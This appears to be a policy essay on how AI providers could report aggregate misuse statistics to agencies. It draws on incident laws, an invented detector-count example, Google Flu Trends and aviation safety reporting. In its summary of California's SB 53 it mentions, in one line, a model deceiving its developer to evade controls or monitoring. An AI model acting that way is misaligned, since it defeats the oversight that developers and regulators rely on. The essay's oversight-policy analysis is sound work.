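A health agency that wants to know whether more people are asking about a dangerous drug combination needs a reliable count. It doesn't need names, which a bank's suspicious activity report or a police referral would include. Providers have the tools to produce such counts, but they publish few about dangers, and hardly any law requires them to.

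### What companies choose to publish

The best-known public source is the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports and datasets about the tasks people give Claude. Anthropic (2026) says it wants to understand AI's economic effects early enough for researchers and policymakers to prepare. Anyone can explore the figures by country, US state and occupation on Anthropic's website.

Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) uses a continuous sample of each day's conversations, whereas earlier editions relied on samples from a single week. The new sample is detailed enough to show changes from hour to hour. Requests for sleep advice, for example, peak at about 5 a.m. Conversations about tax were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the American tax deadline, as on an average day in May, and they dropped sharply two days later. A signal this fast would be useful to an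 agency watching for poisonings.

Anthropic also linked the survey answers of about 9,700 users to a sample of their sessions. A similar survey could ask people what they did after a chatbot told them about mixing medicines, which the conversations alone can't show. But about 30% of the respondents had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers. The index is also about the economy, so it contains little about trends in fraud or threats.

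Most companies publish less than this. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 kinds of disclosure, five of them about usage data. The average score on those five was 25%. Anthropic scored 60%, OpenAI 20%, and Google, Meta and xAI zero. No company gave detailed statistics on how much people used its main model. The business-focused companies Writer and IBM scored 100% and 80%, but the index gives companies credit for explaining why they lack information, and both said they knew little about what their customers' users were doing.

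The average score across all 100 disclosure indicators fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Tougher marking probably explains some of the fall, since 55 of the indicators were new. OpenAI would also score better on usage data today, because it published its large study of ChatGPT only as the scoring was ending. But the number of companies willing to submit a report also halved, from 14 to seven, which the marking does not explain. A public body that relied on companies to volunteer warnings could lose half of its sources in a year.

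### What the incident laws cover

Without compulsory reports, outsiders mostly count the incidents that reach the news. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) shows a record 362 reported incidents in 2025, but that number could rise with press interest even if AI became no more dangerous. Three sets of rules now require developers to file incident reports with a public authority or commit them to doing so.

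| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police |
| New York's RAISE Act | A "critical safety incident" | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
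| EU code of practice | A serious incident that a model has caused or may reasonably have caused | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | The European Commission's AI Office |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
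- A catastrophic risk (a danger to more than 50 people or over $1 billion of property) leads to actual harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

These reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an anonymised summary every year.

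New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the law copies California's definition of catastrophic risk, and the *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* page on Kris Yotam's wiki lists the same four kinds of incident as California's law. The main difference is that developers in New York have 72 hours to report an incident, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, which is about a fifth of the time California allows.

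Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the groups that wrote the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Signing the code is voluntary, but it is one way to meet a binding duty under the EU's AI Act to report serious incidents. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the deadline for a first report as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The company must then send an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

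The threshold for reporting harm to people is lower in the EU than in California. In California, a single death or injury generally counts only if it results from a security breach involving the model's weights or from a loss of control. Under the EU code, serious harm to one person's health can be enough, however the model caused it. The EU duty also applies without proof that the model was to blame, since it covers harm a model is "reasonably suspected" to have caused, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes. It is less clear how strong the suspicion must be, and the law firm Latham & Watkins complains in *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* that the code leaves the criteria for reporting open.

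### A worrying pattern with no incident

Suppose a provider's classifiers block 50 requests for help making a nerve agent in January and 500 in June. As far as anyone knows, nobody has made one. Would the provider have to tell the authorities?

California would not require a report in this case. Most of the incidents on its list involve injury, and nobody has been hurt. A model's deceptive behavior can be reportable without an injury, but the concern here is the users' behavior. The 24-hour rule applies only after a critical safety incident. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risk, but only the risk from their own internal use of their models. New York's list would not require a report either, although the new office can make rules and might use that power to ask for more.

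The EU code comes closer. "Reasonably suspected" lowers the proof needed that a model caused harm, but harm must still have occurred. Less directly, the code requires a signatory to give the AI Office a report before releasing a model, explaining why the model's risks are acceptable, and to update the report if the signatory has reason to think that explanation no longer holds. A tenfold rise in nerve agent requests might require an update if some were getting past the company's classifiers. If the classifiers had blocked every one, the company could argue that its safeguards were working as described.

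According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission expects providers to keep a record of warning signs because it worries that evidence of what led up to an incident is easily lost or overwritten. Such a record would help investigators after an attack, but keeping it doesn't get the information to anyone beforehand.

A few laws and bills require companies to report figures even when nothing has gone wrong, but those figures cover only the company's own actions. Canada's Bill C-34 would make companies publish how many users they refer to the police, and California will soon collect the number of times companion chatbots direct users to crisis services. Neither figure would show a tenfold rise in requests about nerve agents.

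### Proposals to collect more

Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) argue in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that governments should gather this kind of information themselves. Tests before a model's release can't predict everything people will do with it, and outside researchers rarely get access to company data. They use "interconnected" to mean that a government should combine information on which industries use AI, what people do with it, and what harm follows. For instance, usage figures might show that many employers screen job applicants with the same few models. A regulator would then know where to look for discrimination.

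Stein and colleagues suggest that governments start by asking for a short list of figures, including total usage, usage by industry and region, the purposes of requests, and misuse statistics such as refused requests and closed accounts. They expect governments to learn by trial and error which figures are useful. Companies could supply the figures voluntarily, as British payment companies do when they send aggregated data to the Office for National Statistics, or a law could compel them. The Digital Economy Act 2017 already allows the same office to require businesses to answer its surveys.

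Work published in 2025 dealt mostly with incidents. Wan and colleagues point to a growing literature on how to adapt accident and side-effect reporting to AI. In one paper they cite, Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim define an incident as an event that caused or could have caused harm. That definition would include near misses, so some of the blocked nerve agent requests might count. In another, Lindsey Gailmard and colleagues at Stanford favour a system like those that collect reports of harm from medicines. The California expert report that preceded SB 53 also recommended adverse event reporting, and the legislature adopted a narrow version.

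The most practical step in 2026 was Anthropic's pilot with Stanford, Oxford and METR, which showed that a company can answer outsiders' questions about usage with aggregate data. Badly worded questions caused trouble in the pilot, and they would matter even more if someone planned to issue warnings based on the results.

### An invented indicator

Even a simple count can mislead. For example, a provider might tell a regulator how many times a year its detector flags an attempt to get help with a particular kind of weapon.

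| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged attempts | 400 | 900 | +125% |
| Users | 100 million | 150 million | +50% |
| Share of attempts the detector catches | 40% | 60% | +20 points |
| Estimated true attempts | 1,000 | 1,500 | +50% |
| Estimated attempts per million users | 10 | 10 | None |
| Attempts the detector misses | 600 | 600 | None |

The regulator estimates the true number of attempts by dividing the flagged attempts by the share caught, which gives 400 ÷ 0.4 = 1,000 in the first year and 900 ÷ 0.6 = 1,500 in the second. Users also grew by half, so the average user is no more likely to try this than before. The flagged count grew 2.25-fold because the provider had 1.5 times as many users and its detector caught 1.5 times the share of attempts. A newspaper that saw only the top row would report that attempts had more than doubled.

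Whether this is good news depends on what the regulator is worried about. The flat rate per user is reassuring if the concern is that the public is becoming more interested in weapons. But a police force has to deal with the people behind each attempt, and there were 500 more attempts. If the main danger is someone getting real help from the model, the most relevant figure is the number of attempts the detector missed, which stayed at 600.

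So the regulator needs the number of users and the catch rate as well as the count. The provider can easily supply the number of users, but the catch rate is harder to measure because nobody knows how many real attempts the detector missed. The provider could estimate it by having testers send 200 disguised attempts. If the detector catches 120, the estimate is 60%, but with a sample that small the true figure could plausibly be from 53% to 67%. The second year's rate would then be between 9 and 11 attempts per million users, so the regulator couldn't rule out a small rise or a small fall. Real offenders may also be better at disguise than the testers, in which case the true catch rate is lower than the estimate.

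If the regulator cares only about the trend, an easier method is for the provider to keep running the old detector alongside the new one. The old detector, still catching 40%, would flag 600 attempts in the second year, 50% more than in the first, which matches the growth in users. This comparison doesn't require knowing the catch rate, only assuming that it hasn't changed, which will be less true as offenders learn to get around the old detector. The provider has to plan to run both detectors, because it can't run a new detector on last year's API traffic if it deleted that traffic after 30 days.

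The regulator also needs to know how many flags are mistakes. The estimates in the table are based on every flag being correct. If the new detector catches more because it has a lower threshold for flagging, and 20% of its flags are on novelists and chemistry students, only 720 of the 900 are real. The estimate of true attempts then drops to 1,200, or eight per million users. That would be a 20% fall in the rate, although the count seemed to show a doubling.

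The count also depends on how the provider defines an "attempt". One person who sends 300 variations of a prompt in an afternoon could generate a third of the year's flags, so the provider should count accounts as well as attempts. It should also say when it changes its rules or can no longer see some of its traffic. If a large customer moves to zero data retention or to another provider, the count may fall even though nobody is behaving better.

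### Google Flu Trends

In 2008 Google began estimating flu levels in the United States from what people typed into its search engine. Its engineers had tested 50 million search terms and picked 45 whose popularity rose and fell with doctor visits for flu-like illness. Google's estimates were ready in about a day, while official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) took a week or two.

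Google Flu Trends underestimated the first wave of swine flu in 2009. In the winter of 2012–13 it overestimated flu, at one point predicting more than twice as many doctor visits for flu-like illness as the CDC recorded. David Lazer and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2014 that its estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks they examined. A simple projection from three-week-old CDC figures would have been more accurate. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

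Lazer and colleagues suspected that part of the problem was Google's frequent changes to its search engine. If it suggests flu-related searches to someone who has typed "cough", flu searches rise even if flu cases don't. As with the improved detector in the invented example, a change in a company's product looks like a change in the world. Outsiders couldn't test this explanation properly because Google had never published its 45 search terms.

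People discovered that Google's flu estimates were wrong by comparing them with the CDC's counts of doctor visits. Lazer and colleagues also found that combining Google's signal with the CDC's older figures worked better than using either alone. So a private signal can be valuable even when it is a poor substitute for official data. But for some kinds of AI misuse, there may be no independent data to check estimates against. Nobody keeps a count of people trying to make nerve agents, so a wrong estimate could go uncorrected for years.

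### Confidential reporting in aviation

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what their clearance to land allowed. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. That crew had reported it to United's internal safety programme, and United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

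The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a national reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the body that could take away their licences, so NASA took over handling the reports in 1976. NASA removes anything that could identify the people involved, looks for hazards and sends out alerts. The FAA doesn't use the reports to punish anyone, and it waives penalties for most unintentional violations if the pilot reports them within ten days. These protections don't cover crimes or accidents. The scheme has received well over a million reports.

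In the autumn of 1974, United was in much the same position as an AI provider that finds a new kind of attack and fixes only its own product. The Frontier Model Forum shares some warnings, but only among its members. A body playing NASA's role could receive warnings from every provider and pass them on without naming the provider whose safeguards had failed. The Commission's position that an incident report is not an admission of wrongdoing partly matches the FAA's promise, but it offers no relief from penalties.

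The comparison has limits. Pilots report their own honest mistakes and want to avoid repeating them, while AI providers would mostly be reporting on other people, some of whom will try to get around any measures taken in response. NASA's scheme is also good at finding hazards, but NASA warns that voluntary reports can't show how common a problem is, since a rise may only mean that more pilots decided to report. To track trends in AI misuse, a public body would have to collect the same figures from every large provider on a fixed schedule.

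### The case for sharing, and what could go wrong

The main argument for sharing is that it gives agencies earlier warning. Suppose counterfeit sleeping pills start making people ill in one city. Some of those people will ask a chatbot about their symptoms before seeing a doctor, or without ever seeing one. If the local count of such questions jumps on Monday, a health agency could have samples tested and clinics warned by Wednesday. A false alarm would waste a few days' work, which is much less harmful than sending armed police to the wrong house, so the agency can reasonably act on weaker evidence than a referral to the police would need. The argument is strongest for dangers that involve many people, because a lone attacker barely changes the total.

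**Companies say that usage figures are commercial secrets.** Stein and colleagues accept that a breakdown by industry or region could show rivals where to find customers. A regulator can avoid most of this risk by asking only for rates and percentage changes, and only on the few topics it needs. Publishing one total for the whole industry can still reveal a company's figures. If two companies have nearly all the users, each can subtract its own number from the total to estimate the other's fairly well. Statistical offices have dealt with this problem for decades, usually by withholding any figure that one or two firms dominate.

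**Published figures could help offenders.** A would-be weapon maker who sees a catch rate of 40% learns that they would probably not be caught. I think this is a good reason to keep catch rates for sensitive subjects from the public, but not from regulators. The concern matters little for dangers without an offender. For example, nobody would exploit a published figure showing that more people are asking about sleeping pills.

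Stein and colleagues also point out that a company that has to report how much misuse it finds has a reason to find less. In the invented example, the provider's count more than doubled when it improved its detector, so it would look worse than a competitor that had not improved its own and still caught 40% of misuse. Requiring companies to report their catch rate too removes some of this incentive, provided that someone outside the company runs the tests.

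**Civil libertarians will worry that reporting counts will lead to requests for names.** Once an agency knows that 200 people in a city asked about something alarming, it may want to know who they are. The American system that lets banks share information about terrorists now deals mostly with fraud, so it's reasonable to expect that any reporting channel that works will be put to new uses. The choice of topics to count could also do harm, even without names. A government hostile to abortion might want monthly counts of questions about abortion pills in each county, and one worried about unrest might want to know where people are asking about protests.

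Differential privacy can keep a published count from revealing one person's conversation, but protection against a government that asks questions for abusive purposes has to come from law. A statute could list the topics an agency may ask about, forbid it from requesting the underlying conversations, and require it to publish every addition to the list. A later parliament could repeal these limits, which is a fair objection to sharing any data with any state. But providers already hold the conversations, and a government willing to abuse its powers could demand them even without a monitoring scheme.

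**Users might move to models that nobody monitors.** Sharing statistics seems less likely to drive people away than police referrals are, because statistics don't lead to police visits. The bigger difficulty is that when offenders leave for other reasons, the statistics no longer include their misuse. Stein and colleagues point out that downloadable models often run in the cloud, so a host may be able to supply usage figures even when the developer can't. That doesn't cover models on people's own computers, so a fall in detected misuse doesn't by itself show a regulator that misuse has fallen. A sudden rise is more informative, once the provider has ruled out a change in its detector.

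### Who should receive the figures

| Design | Who sees the data | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public statistics | Everyone | Anyone can question them | They have to leave out catch rates and other details that would help offenders |
| Confidential reports to an agency | Officials | They can include sensitive details | The public can't tell whether the agency acted on them, and companies may fear penalties |
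| Independent intermediary | Its own staff; others get pooled results | It can combine rivals' data and check their methods | It needs money, legal protection and very good security |
| Researcher access | Approved researchers | They can ask questions nobody had planned | It is slow, and the company may choose the researchers and the questions |

Public statistics suit subjects such as health and emotional reliance on chatbots, where openness does little harm. They should include the number of users and note any change in method. The Economic Index shows that a company can publish detailed figures regularly, but also that it will choose the subjects itself if no one else sets them.

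A confidential report can include more detail than a public one, and for weapons and hacking it may be the only option. SB 53 already has the basic parts, with a state office that receives private reports and publishes an anonymised summary. The legislature could extend it to cover large changes in a short list of indicators. The choice of recipient matters because an emergency services office can coordinate a response to an attack but may have nobody who can tell whether an increase is real or the result of a better classifier. A security agency might have the experts but would be tempted to ask for names.

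Aviation also has an intermediary for large-scale data. Since 2007, American airlines have given flight records and safety reports to a programme called ASIAS, which the non-profit MITRE runs for the FAA and the industry. MITRE pools the data so that an airline can compare itself with the average without seeing any rival's records, and the participants have agreed not to use the results for punishment. An AI version could run the same test attempts on every provider's detector, which would make the catch rates comparable. It could also detect a rise across several providers that was too small at each one to cause concern. It should collect only counts, because a central store of every company's chats would be a major target for hackers and subpoenas.

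Researcher access works best as a check on the other designs. In Anthropic's pilot, the company ran the analysis itself, so researchers could study Claude's users but couldn't independently audit the company. A law could let an accredited team choose the questions and test the company's classifiers on site. This would be too slow to catch a bad batch of pills, but it would show whether the monthly figures were reliable.

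I would start with the intermediary and with a danger that somebody already measures. American poison centres upload their calls to a national database almost in real time. A pilot could compare those calls with the number of chatbot conversations about the same drugs, region by region, for a year before anyone issued a warning based on the chats. If conversations rose before calls did, health agencies would have a useful new signal. If they didn't, the pilot would show that before anyone relied on the chats, whereas Google Flu Trends published its estimates before its flaws were known.
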